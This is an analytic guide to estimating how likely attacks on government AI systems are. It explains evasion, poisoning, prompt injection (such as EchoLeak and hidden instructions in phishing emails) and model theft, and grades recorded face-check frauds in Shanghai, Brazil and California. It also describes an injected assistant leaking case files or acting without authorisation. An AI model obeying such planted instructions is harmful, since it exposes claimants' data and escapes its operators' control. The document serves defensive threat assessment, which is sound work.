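# Assessing the threat of attacks on government AI systems when few incidents are recorded

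## What analysts are asked to judge about attacks on government AI

Analysts who assess the threat to a government AI system judge how likely someone is to attack it within a given time, and how well founded that estimate is. A government AI system is one that a public body runs, or buys and relies on, to do its work. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system err, leak information, act wrongly or stop working. This excludes criminals' use of chatbots to write better phishing emails, because the AI is then the tool rather than the target. The threat is hard to judge because researchers have published many working attacks on AI systems, but few attacks on government AI systems appear on the public record. Analysts have to tell officials how much weight to give each of these facts when making a decision.

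In an invented case, a benefits agency wants an AI assistant to read its incoming email, summarise each message for a caseworker and draft a reply. The head of security objects that researchers have diverted assistants of this kind more than once. In 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The Next Web reported that the attack required no action from the user, because instructions planted in a document took effect when Copilot processed it. Two other attacks on Copilot products, Reprompt and SearchLeak, needed a single click. The programme manager replies that the agency knows of no public body that has suffered such an attack. Both are right about the facts. The director, who must approve or refuse the plan, asks an analyst how likely an attack is over the next year.

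The case is not far from existing practice. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a tool that reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day, flags people who may need urgent help and sorts the remaining post by theme. DWP wrote of the tool's risks that "No key risk was identified at any stage". The design gives that claim some support, because the model can only attach a label to a letter, staff look at the flagged letters before anyone acts, and the system has no connection to the internet. An assistant that writes replies and can open other records has much less protection, so DWP's experience is a weaker precedent for the invented agency than it first appears.

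### The systems governments use

Assistants are one of several kinds of government AI. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, including chatbots, text summaries, predictive models and identity verification, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Of these, 102 run on some version of Copilot, so the published flaws concern a family of products that agencies already use. Face recognition checks whether an applicant matches the photograph on an identity document, or searches a set of images for a suspect. Law enforcement is a large user of AI in general. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 54% of the Department of Justice's listed uses support law enforcement.

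Fraud-scoring models rank claims or claimants by how suspicious they look. DWP has built several for benefit claims, and a caseworker reviews what they flag. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use image recognition to pick out objects in pictures from drones and other sensors. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, treats this use as important to national security. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report to the federal inventory, so it leaves out systems that a foreign state would have strong reasons to attack.

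### Four kinds of attack

**Evasion** means giving a finished system an input designed to make the system misjudge it. Lohn altered a photograph of a Georgetown University building that an image classifier had labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. After a series of changes too small for most people to notice, the same classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which small changes move its answer furthest in the desired direction, make them, and repeat. An attacker without a copy can send the system trial inputs and observe the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 trials. Evasion also works with physical objects. Researchers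 printed spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody else, though the fraudsters who have tried to fool identity checks for US unemployment benefits used masks, wigs and deepfakes instead.

**Poisoning** happens earlier, while the system is learning. The attacker slips altered examples into the training data, or tampers with the model before the customer receives it. The system may get worse at everything, or it may fail only when a trigger appears. Researchers have trained face-recognition models that behave normally until someone appears wearing a particular pair of sunglasses. Lohn describes a slower version, in which someone who wants to get malware past an antivirus program first distributes harmless code that resembles it, so that the program learns to treat such code as safe. A fraud-scoring model that an agency retrains on past claims could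 be vulnerable to the same method. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over the training. But a public body that buys a model from a supplier has to trust everyone who handled it before delivery, and it cannot inspect the model's numerical parameters for sabotage the way a programmer can read source code.

**Prompt injection** is the attack that worries the invented agency's head of security. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is to work on as text through the same channel, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone who places instructions in that material may therefore divert the model from its task. The injection is indirect when the instructions sit in a web page, file or email that the model reads on a user's behalf, and the user is then usually the victim.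 An attack on a mailbox assistant could make it give a false summary, leave out a message, or forward correspondence to a stranger. Defences include filters and special training, but Vassilev and colleagues found none that stops every technique, and they suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. For *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Boero (2026) interviewed five experts at a French security conference in October 2026 and reported that even the best models could not yet fend off the attack.

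**Theft** can target the model or the data behind it. To copy a model, an attacker sends it many inputs, records the outputs and trains an imitation on the pairs. The imitation is valuable in itself, and it also makes evasion easier. A fraudster with a good copy of a fraud-scoring model, for example, could test versions of a claim in private until one scored low. To steal data, an attacker studies the model's answers for traces of the records it was trained on. Even learning that a person's record was in the training set can do harm, for example if the set consists of patients with a rare disease. Stealing data through an assistant can be more direct, because a prompt injection can make the assistant disclose documents it has permission to read. A single email may then count as both prompt injection and data theft.

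### Threat, vulnerability and risk

The four descriptions above all concern vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. A threat is an actor with the intent, capability and opportunity to cause harm. Official usage is often looser. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, for example, counts storms, hardware faults and human mistakes as sources of threat alongside hostile attacks. The same guide describes risk as typically a function of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

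In the mail case, the vulnerability is that the assistant may follow instructions written by strangers. The threat might be a gang that wants to redirect benefit payments and knows how to hide instructions in an email. The gang would almost certainly have the opportunity, because anyone can write to a public body. The risk depends heavily on what the agency lets the assistant do, even though the vulnerability stays the same. A successful injection misleads one caseworker about one message if the assistant only summarises mail, but diverts a claimant's payments if it can also change their bank details.

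NIST's guide splits likelihood into the chance that somebody starts an attack within a stated period and the chance that an attack, once started, does harm. This distinction shows why the head of security and the programme manager misunderstand each other. A laboratory demonstration is evidence mostly about the second chance. For the first, the guide directs analysts to the adversary's intent, capability and targeting.

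Some evidence of intent and capability has begun to appear. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents. In October, the security vendor Barracuda analysed phishing emails that contained a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the sample came from a public-sector domain and listed the same mailbox as sender and recipient. That is uncomfortably close to the agency's plan. However, it is evidence only of an attempt, since the published account does not show an assistant acting on the message. Barracuda also did not say how widespread the campaign was.

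### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable the analyst judges an event to be. Confidence is how well founded that judgement is, given the quantity and quality of the evidence and the reasoning. Two people can give the same likelihood with very different confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and got heads about half the time can put the chance of heads at one half with high confidence. Someone who has never seen the coin, and has heard a rumour that it is bent, may also say one half, but with low confidence because they have almost no evidence.

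Intelligence agencies have had to distinguish explicitly between how likely something is and how confident they are in that judgement. The US intelligence community's analytic standard, *ICD 203*, sets a fixed scale of words for likelihood, treats confidence separately, and requires analysts to note what makes them uncertain, such as old information or gaps in it. In January 2025, for example, the CIA released its judgement that COVID-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one, and attached "low confidence" to it. The agency had no new intelligence, only a fresh analysis of what it already held, and it still regarded both origins as plausible. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* explained that the label meant the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. The judgement was therefore weakly supported and might change,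 but the CIA still considered a research-related origin more likely.

Suppose the analyst tells the benefits agency's director that a successful attack within the year is unlikely. If confidence is high because many similar agencies have run such assistants for years under close monitoring, the director has a good reason to go ahead. If confidence is low because hardly anyone has looked for attacks, the same estimate is a reason to run a small trial with careful logging, which would produce some of the missing evidence.

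### Two opposite errors

The director could make the mistake of treating every demonstration as a coming attack, though there are reasonable grounds for doing so. Lohn wrote in 2020 that machine learning systems were "rife with vulnerabilities", that attack code had already spread widely and that defenders appeared to be losing. He concluded that developers should expect adversaries to be adept at exploiting the weaknesses. Waiting for the first recorded attack before acting also does nothing to protect the agency that suffers it.

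The hard part is judging whether a weakness will lead to an attack. Somebody must want the result and find this route easier than the alternatives, and a fraudster who can already deceive a caseworker with an ordinary email may have no use for a hidden prompt. NIST observes that even sophisticated attackers tend to choose the easiest route. Vassilev and colleagues list several cases in which researchers evaded commercial malware detectors and email filters. None led to an attack in the wild, meaning one by real attackers outside research and authorised tests. Lohn did not want machine learning prohibited, and left policymakers to weigh the risk in each case.

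Security researchers are prone to this error because their job is to find weaknesses, and they mostly publish the attempts that succeeded. Companies that sell defences have a commercial reason to agree with them. Officials responsible for security also have a reason to agree, because they will have to answer for a breach but seldom for the agency's failure to buy a useful tool.

The opposite mistake is to treat the lack of recorded attacks as evidence of safety. This view has some merit too, because many dangers that experts warn about never occur, and refusing a tool means losing its benefits. DWP, for example, built its scanner partly so that letters mentioning suicide or domestic abuse would reach trained staff sooner. Past frequency is also a sound guide to floods and disk failures, and NIST names historical evidence as a basis for estimating how likely such events are. The argument appeals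 to ministers, suppliers of the assistants and programme managers who have promised savings, because they see the benefits every day while an attack remains hypothetical.

Unlike a flood, an adversary chooses when to strike and may wait until a target is worth attacking. The US federal inventory more than doubled in a single year, so much of the clean record comes from systems that have had little time to attract attackers. Someone also has to notice an attack before it can be recorded. Vassilev and colleagues describe detecting attacks on a model as an ongoing challenge. If an attack makes an AI assistant silently omit an email from a summary, the caseworker reading it sees nothing to report.

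To avoid both errors, an analyst first settles which event and systems the question covers, then grades the recorded attacks and decides how much weight to give the absence of others. They next consider laboratory results and base rates, meaning how often better-recorded kinds of attack occur in a defined group over a defined time. From this evidence, the analyst estimates how likely the event is, reports that likelihood and their confidence in it to the director, and revises both as new evidence arrives.

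## Defining the question and counting the systems exposed

The question "Are government AI systems under attack?" is too vague to answer usefully. Someone could say yes because a student once got a council's chatbot to write a rude poem, or no because nobody has publicly shown that a foreign state sabotaged a military image classifier. Neither answer would help the benefits agency's director decide about the email assistant. In NIST's guide, analysts start with the decision their assessment must support, then set its scope, including the organisations, technology and time frame it covers. For attacks on AI systems, analysts have five choices to make.

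### Five choices

The choice of which systems to count can change the answer more than new evidence would. Suppose that each of 100 assistants has a 1% chance of being successfully attacked within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is successfully attacked is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A minister responsible for all 100 should therefore be given a very different estimate from a director responsible for one.

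The type of attack matters because each type needs different access. Someone poisoning a model has to reach the training data or the supplier, whereas anyone with an email address can try a prompt injection on a mail assistant. A question about one type is easier to answer, but readers are more likely to misread the answer. NIST calls it "threat shifting" when adversaries respond to a defence by changing their timing, target, resources or method. If the agency blocks hidden instructions, fraudsters may go back to deceiving caseworkers directly. The estimate for prompt injection would then fall while the agency's losses stayed the same.

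Naming an actor, such as a fraud gang or a foreign intelligence service, makes intent and capability easier to judge, but the analyst must then set aside every incident whose perpetrator is unknown. The director has to protect claimants' data from all outsiders, so for this decision the analyst can reasonably include any outsider.

The analyst must also say whether to count attempts, successes or harm. The phishing email Barracuda found, which hid instructions for an AI assistant, was an attempt. It would have succeeded if an assistant had followed the instructions, and done harm if a claimant's records had then left the agency. One person can make thousands of attempts in an afternoon, so the number of attempts may be very high even if none did harm.

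A forecast needs a time period, because almost any attack becomes likely given enough time. NIST's examples are the next six months, the next year and the time until a stated milestone. The analyst also needs to decide how far back to look for evidence, and this period need not match the forecast's. Looking further back gives more evidence, but some of it will concern models that suppliers have since replaced.

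The director's question is now how likely it is that, within a year of launch, an outsider's hidden instructions will make this assistant leak data or take an unauthorised action.

### From an attempt to harm

NIST last revised its guide in 2012. Analysts judge the chance of an attempt and the chance that an attempt does harm, then combine the two into an overall likelihood. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* gives the example of attempts to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The owner estimates how often such attacks will come and how often one will take the site down.

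NIST does not prescribe a formula for combining the two judgements. If both are probabilities and the analyst expects at most one attempt, it is natural to multiply them. A 30% chance of an attempt and a 10% chance that the attempt does harm give a 3% chance of a harmful attack.

Multiplying in this way gives too low a figure when attempts are frequent. NIST therefore suggests that when an attack is almost certain to occur, analysts consider how often it will occur. Suppose an agency expects 40 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of doing harm. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful attack is about 33%. But the attempts may not be independent. If the assistant ignores an email, receiving 40 copies of it adds little danger. An attacker who learns from each failure may also become more likely to succeed with every try.

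The chance that an attempt does harm depends on the system's defences and on what NIST calls predisposing conditions, such as whether the system has any network connection. For AI systems, it helps to split this chance further, into the chance that the model obeys a hidden instruction and the chance that damage follows if it does. For example, an assistant might try to forward a case file to a stranger, but the agency's mail server might block the message. This would count as a successful attack in a test of the model alone, even though no data leaked.

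An analyst estimating likelihood counts both a leaked telephone number and a leak of ten thousand case files as harm, and considers the difference between them only when assessing risk.

### Hard cases

It is unclear whether some incidents should be counted, and an analyst who decides case by case will tend to favour the answer they already expect. It is better to set the counting rules before looking at the record.

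A supplier's product counts when a public body relies on it, and the US federal inventory follows a similar rule. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to list their uses of AI whether they or a third party developed or bought the product. Leaving out suppliers' products would exclude most uses, since Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details. If one intrusion at a supplier affects 30 agencies' systems, the analyst should record one attack and 30 affected systems. All 30 belong in a rate per system, but they do not represent 30 separate decisions to attack. A published flaw such as EchoLeak should not be included in either count until someone uses it against a public body.

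A breach of a server running a model counts if the intruder set out to copy, alter or disable the model, or to take data from the AI system, but not if the intruder only stole payroll files stored on the same machine. Ransomware that shuts down a whole data centre is harder to classify, because the AI system stops working along with everything else. Unless evidence shows that the attackers were targeting the AI system, the analyst should leave the case out of the count and note it separately. Otherwise the count will rise whenever agencies move AI onto shared servers, even if nobody has become more interested in attacking it.

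An attack has to be deliberate but need not be malicious, so a citizen who tries to trick a public chatbot into writing a rude poem for fun is attacking it. If the chatbot writes the poem, the attack has succeeded. Whether it has also done harm depends on what follows, and a day of mockery in the press is much less serious than a claimant acting on false advice about benefits. The analyst can count such cases as successful attacks but not as data leaks.

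An AI agent that attacks an ordinary government website is attacking conventional software, not a government AI system. The 2026 cases in which AI agents probed government websites therefore belong in a separate count. If an agent planted instructions for an AI assistant that the public body used, the assistant would be the target, and the case would count as an attack on a government AI system.

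### Counting exposure

If analysts find no attacks on ten AI systems in a month, that is weak evidence that attacks are rare. The evidence is stronger if they find none on a thousand systems over several years, provided that somebody would have noticed and reported one. Analysts therefore measure exposure in system-years, where one system-year is one AI system in use for one year. An assistant put into use on 1 July adds half a system-year to that calendar year's total.

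The US federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Some may not have been open to attack that year, because agencies also have to list uses that they are still developing or have recently retired. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, divides most of the uses into four groups by stage. The remainder below is the total minus those four groups.

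| Stage | Uses listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| Remainder | 338 |
| Total | 3,611 |

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) put the number deployed or piloted at 1,818. That equals the sum of the pilots, the deployed uses and the remainder, so it probably includes uses whose stage is unclear. A careful estimate is that between 1,480 and 1,818 listed uses were in service, about half the headline total or less.

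The inventory's growth is also a poor measure of how fast new targets are appearing. The doubling that GovExec reported starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, but FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and Brookings both put the rise at about 70%, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,100. Part of the rise came from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research projects and had not greatly changed its use of AI. The start dates that OMB collects for pilots and operational uses are more helpful for counting system-years than the yearly totals. An analyst also has to keep old editions, because a use appears in only one more inventory after it is retired.

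The list has large gaps. OMB exempts the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems at any other agency, and most basic and applied research. Agencies may also withhold a use from the public version where the law allows. Brookings adds that the inventory leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

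A rule about everyday software matters more for the email assistant than any of these exemptions. OMB lets agencies report common commercial uses once, collectively, unless the use is "high-impact". The list of common uses includes sorting incoming email and drafting documents, so an assistant like the invented agency's could be missing from the 3,611. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by a federal finance law had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes a separate file with estimated licence counts for its collective entries, which gives some idea of how many people one entry can cover.

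Britain's register is smaller and has different gaps. Central government bodies publish a record for each tool that falls under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. The total had reached 125 when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared in 2026. Much of that growth probably came from departments catching up with the new requirement, since the government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for relevant tools that departments already had in March that year.

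The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. It includes some statistical models that few people would call AI, and excludes internal chatbots and civil servants' occasional use of Copilot. Departments can leave out sensitive details, or in rare cases the whole record, for reasons such as national security. A tool that summarises the public's submissions for officials who then make decisions needs a record, so the benefits agency's assistant would probably appear in the British register, although an American agency might be able to include it in a collective entry. Adding the two countries' totals would combine counts made under different rules.

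Even with a complete register, the analyst would have to decide what counts as one system. A chatbot with 10,000 users could count as one system or as 10,000. For poisoning, it makes sense to count it as one, because a sabotaged model affects everyone who uses it. For indirect prompt injection, the number of separate mailboxes or the volume of outside messages may better indicate how many openings an attacker has. Counting in system-years ignores this difference, so an assistant that reads ten emails a day counts as much as one that reads 25,000. The unit is still useful if the analyst applies it consistently to attacks and exposure, and compares systems that do roughly similar work.

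### The invented example

Neither register provides the benefits agency's analyst with a ready-made count of similar assistants. Suppose the analyst instead compiles a list from contract notices and enquiries to other public bodies, and finds 500 language-model assistants that read material from outsiders. Each organisation's assistant counts as one system, however many staff use it. All 500 have run for the past two years, which gives 500 × 2 = 1,000 system-years. If 200 had started only a year ago, the total would be 800.

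| Choice | Setting in the example |
|---|---|
| Systems | 500 government language-model assistants that read outside material |
| Attack type | Indirect prompt injection |
| Actor | Any outsider, except an authorised tester |
| What counts | A data leak or an unauthorised action |
| Period | The past two years for evidence, the next year for the forecast |

The analyst searches what became public over the two years for such an event at any of the 500 and finds none. The search does not include the assistants' logs. Neither a hidden instruction that an assistant ignored nor a red team's successful test would have counted.

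The definition also excludes an injection that only makes the assistant write a false summary. Such a summary could still hurt a claimant by keeping a plea for urgent help from reaching a caseworker, so the director needs to know that the estimate will not cover it. The analyst could widen the definition to include false summaries, but they are even less likely than leaks to appear in the public record on which the estimate would rely.

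## Finding and grading the attacks already on record

The programme manager at the invented benefits agency knows of no attack on another public body's email assistant, but other kinds of government AI system have been attacked. Criminals have got past face checks that protected a tax platform in Shanghai, unemployment benefits in California and the Brazilian government's main portal for public services. All of them wanted money. These cases are strong evidence about face checks but much weaker evidence about other government AI.

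### The Shanghai tax case

Two people surnamed Wu and Zhou fooled a government-run face-recognition check in Shanghai and used the access to issue false tax invoices. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reported that they used high-definition photographs and personal information bought on an online black market. According to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*, they animated the photographs to make the faces appear to nod, blink and open their mouths. This was presumably meant to beat a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. The pair then sent invoices through a shell company to its supposed clients.

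They also hijacked phone cameras, though accounts of this step differ. Biometric Update describes people trying to identify themselves by video while their recordings were not sent anywhere. A review for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), describes a "camera hijack attack" that bypassed live face recognition. This suggests the pair replaced the camera's live picture with their prepared video. The difference matters because tampering with an attacker's own phone takes much less skill and luck than taking over a victim's.

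The meaning of the sum has changed as the case has been retold. The South China Morning Post gave US$76.2 million, or 500 million yuan, as the value of the false invoices. Biometric Update wrote that the two had allegedly "netted" that amount. MITRE (2023), an American non-profit that runs a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS, later reported "losses of over $77 million". But an invoice's face value is neither the seller's income nor the treasury's loss. A company usually buys a false invoice to claim costs it did not incur or tax credits it has not earned, so the lost tax would normally be a fraction of the face value. The analyst should record $76 million as the value of the invoices and leave the loss blank.

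These documents all report the attack, but they do not confirm it independently. Biometric Update relied on the South China Morning Post, which relied on a Chinese newspaper, the Xinhua Daily Telegraph. Shanghai authorities had announced online that they prosecuted the pair. The British review cites a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. The case has at most two separate sources, and only one if Ant Group's team also relied on the prosecution.

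### Operation Face Off

On 13 May 2025, Brazil's federal police launched Operation Face Off against a group that had broken into accounts on gov.br, the country's online portal for federal services. According to the police note reported by Cavalcante (2025) in *Fraudes no Gov.br são mais uma crise para o governo Lula*, the group simulated other people's facial features to pass the face check and took full control of the victims' profiles. Police carried out five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants across nine states. The suspects could face charges of aggravated intrusion into a computer device and criminal association. The website Brownpipe's English summary of the police release, written with AI and reviewed by a person, matches this account.

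Neither of these sources gives the number of victims. The widely repeated figure of about 3,000 accounts appears in two later articles by consultants. Souza Júnior (2025) used it in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* nine days after the operation, and Sylvio Sobreira Vieira repeated it in June in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025). Neither writer explains where it came from. The police may well have given it to reporters, but an analyst cannot assume so. It would also be wrong to say the group opened 3,000 accounts, because the police described unauthorised access to the victims' accounts.

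According to the same two articles, the group made money by claiming leftover funds in the names of dead people and by taking out loans in the names of living ones through Meu INSS, the social security institute's app. Vieira adds that the group used manipulated videos, images altered with AI and highly realistic 3D masks. By his account, the false faces blinked, smiled and turned convincingly enough to pass the liveness check. In their note, as Cavalcante reported it, the police mention only sophisticated techniques of facial alteration. The evidence that the attack happened is therefore stronger than the evidence for either the number of accounts or the list of methods.

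Under the counting rules set earlier, gov.br is one system, and a single campaign against it is one attack no matter how many accounts the group entered. The figure of 3,000 measures the scale of the harm. Counting it as 3,000 attacks and dividing by system-years would give a rate that is far too high.

### California, and some cases to leave out

From October 2020 to December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims with California's Employment Development Department. The department relied on ID.me, a private service that compares an applicant's selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The man made driving licences in stolen names with pictures of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The state paid him at least $3.4 million. According to the British review, ID.me and the department discovered the fraud and alerted federal authorities.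 In May 2023 he was convicted of this and another fraud and sentenced to six years and nine months.

The face comparison may have worked correctly, since the selfie and the licence did show the same man. The identity check should have rejected the licence as a forgery. The case counts as an attack on a government AI system if the question covers the whole automated identity check, because the man fooled that check. It does not belong in an estimate of how often criminals defeat face matching alone.

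The review's references also need checking. It cites a 2020 work for the California case, which cannot be the source for a 2023 conviction. The account may well be accurate, but an analyst relying on it should look for the court file.

Some similar cases should not be counted. Brownpipe reports that in another Brazilian operation, police sought 22 arrests over a gang that forged documents with data from compromised gov.br accounts. The gang may have used stolen passwords, so the case should be left out unless there is evidence that the gang beat the face check. An exposed code repository at Clearview AI, whose face-search tool police forces use, gave access to 70,000 video samples. The British review attributes that access to security researchers, so it was not an attack in the wild.

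Other cases involve companies. OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026) describes a group that used deepfake faces to get past telecom firms' checks, take over victims' phone lines and reach their financial accounts. Vieira writes that in October 2024 police in Brazil's Federal District broke up a gang that had used leaked data and deepfakes in more than 550 attempts on customers' bank accounts. OECD's *Criminals Use AI Facial Comparison to Commit Identity Fraud in Brazil* (2026) reports a simpler method, in which criminals use face-comparison tools to find someone who looks like the victim. That account relies on Serasa Experian, a credit-data company that sells fraud prevention. These cases don't belong in a count of attacks on government AI, but they are good evidence of capability, because a gang that can fool a bank's face check can try the same method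 on a ministry's.

### What the incident databases collect

An analyst looking for more cases will probably start with the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and MITRE ATLAS. All three are useful, but none is a list of attacks on AI, so an analyst who relies on a total from any of them will misjudge the threat.

The AI Incident Database is a community project that collects reports of harm. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). An incident is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, whatever the cause, so the database includes a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that contributed to a market crash.

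Government systems appear in the AI Incident Database, though often as the cause of the harm. *Facial Recognition Pilot in Bahia Reportedly Targeted Black and Poor People* concerns a local government's system in Brazil that produced few hits. Another entry describes a face recognition system in Buenos Aires that wrongly flagged at least 140 people because of errors in a database. Officials may also have misused that system for surveillance. Neither case involves an outsider deceiving the AI. Krawczyk and colleagues list law enforcement and public administration among the most affected sectors in a related set of incident data, but that finding covers harm of every kind, not attacks specifically.

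Selecting only entries marked as deliberate may exclude many real attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors nearly always fill in the basic fields, such as the title, date, system and harmed party. The fields for attacker intent and type of failure are optional, and contributors fill them in inconsistently. It is safer to search the full text for the target, then check the pages that group incidents by the people or organisations involved. An analyst still has to read each result. The AI Incident Database's page for *General public of Brazil*, for example, includes a man arrested for allegedly using deepfakes of a television host to sell people worthless restaurant vouchers, which was not an attack on an AI system.

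The OECD's monitor collects and classifies news stories automatically. Its summaries are labeled as AI-generated and carry a warning that they do not represent the OECD's official views. Automation makes the monitor fast and broad, but an entry only points to a news story and is not a second source for it. An entry's wording can also make a relevant attack easy to miss. In the telecom case, the explanation focuses on the criminals' use of generative AI to make the false faces. Someone searching for attacks on AI could pass over it, although the criminals also had to defeat a biometric check.

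Adding the two databases together would count some events twice. OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle Deepfake Scam Using Celebrity AI Videos* (2025) covers a fraud that took more than 20 million reais from people who saw false advertisements on social media. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the same scam, dated 1 October 2025. That is the reported end of the scam, when police made arrests, but the fraud began in August 2024. An analyst counting by these dates would therefore assign more than a year of offences to October 2025.

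ATLAS is closest to what the analyst needs because it describes attacks and the methods behind them. But MITRE states that the catalogue draws on both observed attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. MITRE also offers protected or anonymised reporting, so the public list may omit cases that some of its partners know about.

The British review shows how much this mixture matters. Its table describes 22 cases, many of them red-team exercises like those in ATLAS. In 17 of them the actor was a researcher, a red team or somebody who found a flaw and told the developers. That leaves five:

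- the Shanghai tax fraud
- the California unemployment fraud
- Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse
- a malicious package that reached users of PyTorch, a software library for machine learning
- a flood of altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files

Only the two frauds hit government AI systems. Larger totals call for the same caution. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one study that counted 500 adversarial attacks in an ATLAS dataset and another that found 89 "real-world" attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. Neither figure should be used to calculate a base rate until somebody has removed the exercises and checked who the victims were.

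The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is even further from being a record of attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 weaknesses and ten reports on its public site. One report describes a language model that judged a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on the country named in it, which is a fault in the model but not an attack.

Language is another source of bias. The British review searched only English-language material and reported finding few suitable real-world cases. The Shanghai case first appeared in Chinese, and most of the detail on Operation Face Off is in Portuguese. Searches in English tend to find such cases late, if at all, and in accounts several steps removed from the original source.

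Searching for the target and the crime therefore works better than searching for the word "attack". Prosecutors in Shanghai were pursuing tax fraud, and Brazil's police described digital fraud on gov.br accounts. An analyst could combine the name of a public service with terms such as "facial biometrics", "identity theft" or "false claims", in the country's own language, then trace each result to the earliest statement by a court, the police or the victim. The counting rules apply only after this step, because an analyst who applies them to a database summary is classifying the summary-writer's choice of words.

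### What France's CERT-FR reported

France's cyber-security agency, ANSSI, and its incident-response team, CERT-FR, offer a different kind of evidence because they deal with incidents that may never reach the press. ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, published on 4 February 2026, reviews the threat in 2025. The agency wrote that it was not yet aware of any poisoning incident, though it considered tampering with a generative model's training data a real risk. It thought the people likely to target AI systems were similar to those who attack conventional computer systems.

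ANSSI said attackers could target a language model during its training, its integration into other systems and its everyday use. The agency also warned that a compromised model could expose any system connected to it, especially if the organisation had not separated them properly.

Most of the actual events in the report are not clearly attacks on AI systems. In 2022 and 2023, criminals used password-stealing malware to take over more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts, which they then sold. Such malware collects many kinds of saved password, so the thefts do not show that anyone was trying to attack an AI system. In June 2023, Samsung employees leaked sensitive information about semiconductors through ChatGPT, but no attacker was involved. "Slopsquatting" is closer to an attack on AI. Coding assistants sometimes invent the names of software packages, and attackers publish malware under those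 names for programmers to install. ANSSI reported that attackers use this method but named no government victim.

ANSSI's report is easy to misquote in two ways. When ANSSI wrote that it knew of no cyberattack on French targets carried out with the help of AI, it was referring to attackers using AI as a tool. Its statement that it had seen no incidents appears in the passage on poisoning, and it made no such statement about prompt injection. The report also covers only generative AI, so it leaves out face recognition, the technology involved in the best-documented attacks on governments.

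### Grading the cases

Intelligence services have long graded a source separately from the information it supplies, because a reliable source can pass on a false report. The Admiralty code, which NATO countries use, grades the source from A to F and the information from 1 to 6. An analyst grading a reported attack on AI also has to ask whether the attacker deceived or damaged the AI itself and whether the victim confirmed the event.

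In the table below, a source has high reliability if it is a court record or a first-hand statement by the victim or the police, medium reliability if it relays such a statement, and low reliability if it gives no origin for the claim. Corroboration depends on how many separate origins a claim has, not how many articles repeat it.

| Case or claim | Source reliability | Corroboration | AI itself attacked? | Victim confirmed? | Treatment |
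|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax platform, from 2018 | Medium: press and a review relaying a prosecution | One origin, perhaps two | Yes, the face check | Indirectly, through local authorities | Count as a success; loss unknown |
| California unemployment claims, 2020–21 | Medium: a review relaying a conviction | Supplier, state agency and court | Partly: forged licences passed, but the faces matched | Yes, according to the review | Count for identity checks, not for face matching |
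| Operation Face Off, 2025 | Medium: press relaying a police note | One origin, the federal police | Yes, the face check | Indirectly, through the police | Count as a success |
| About 3,000 gov.br accounts in Face Off | Low: two articles that give no origin | Unknown | Not applicable | No | Use only as a rough scale |
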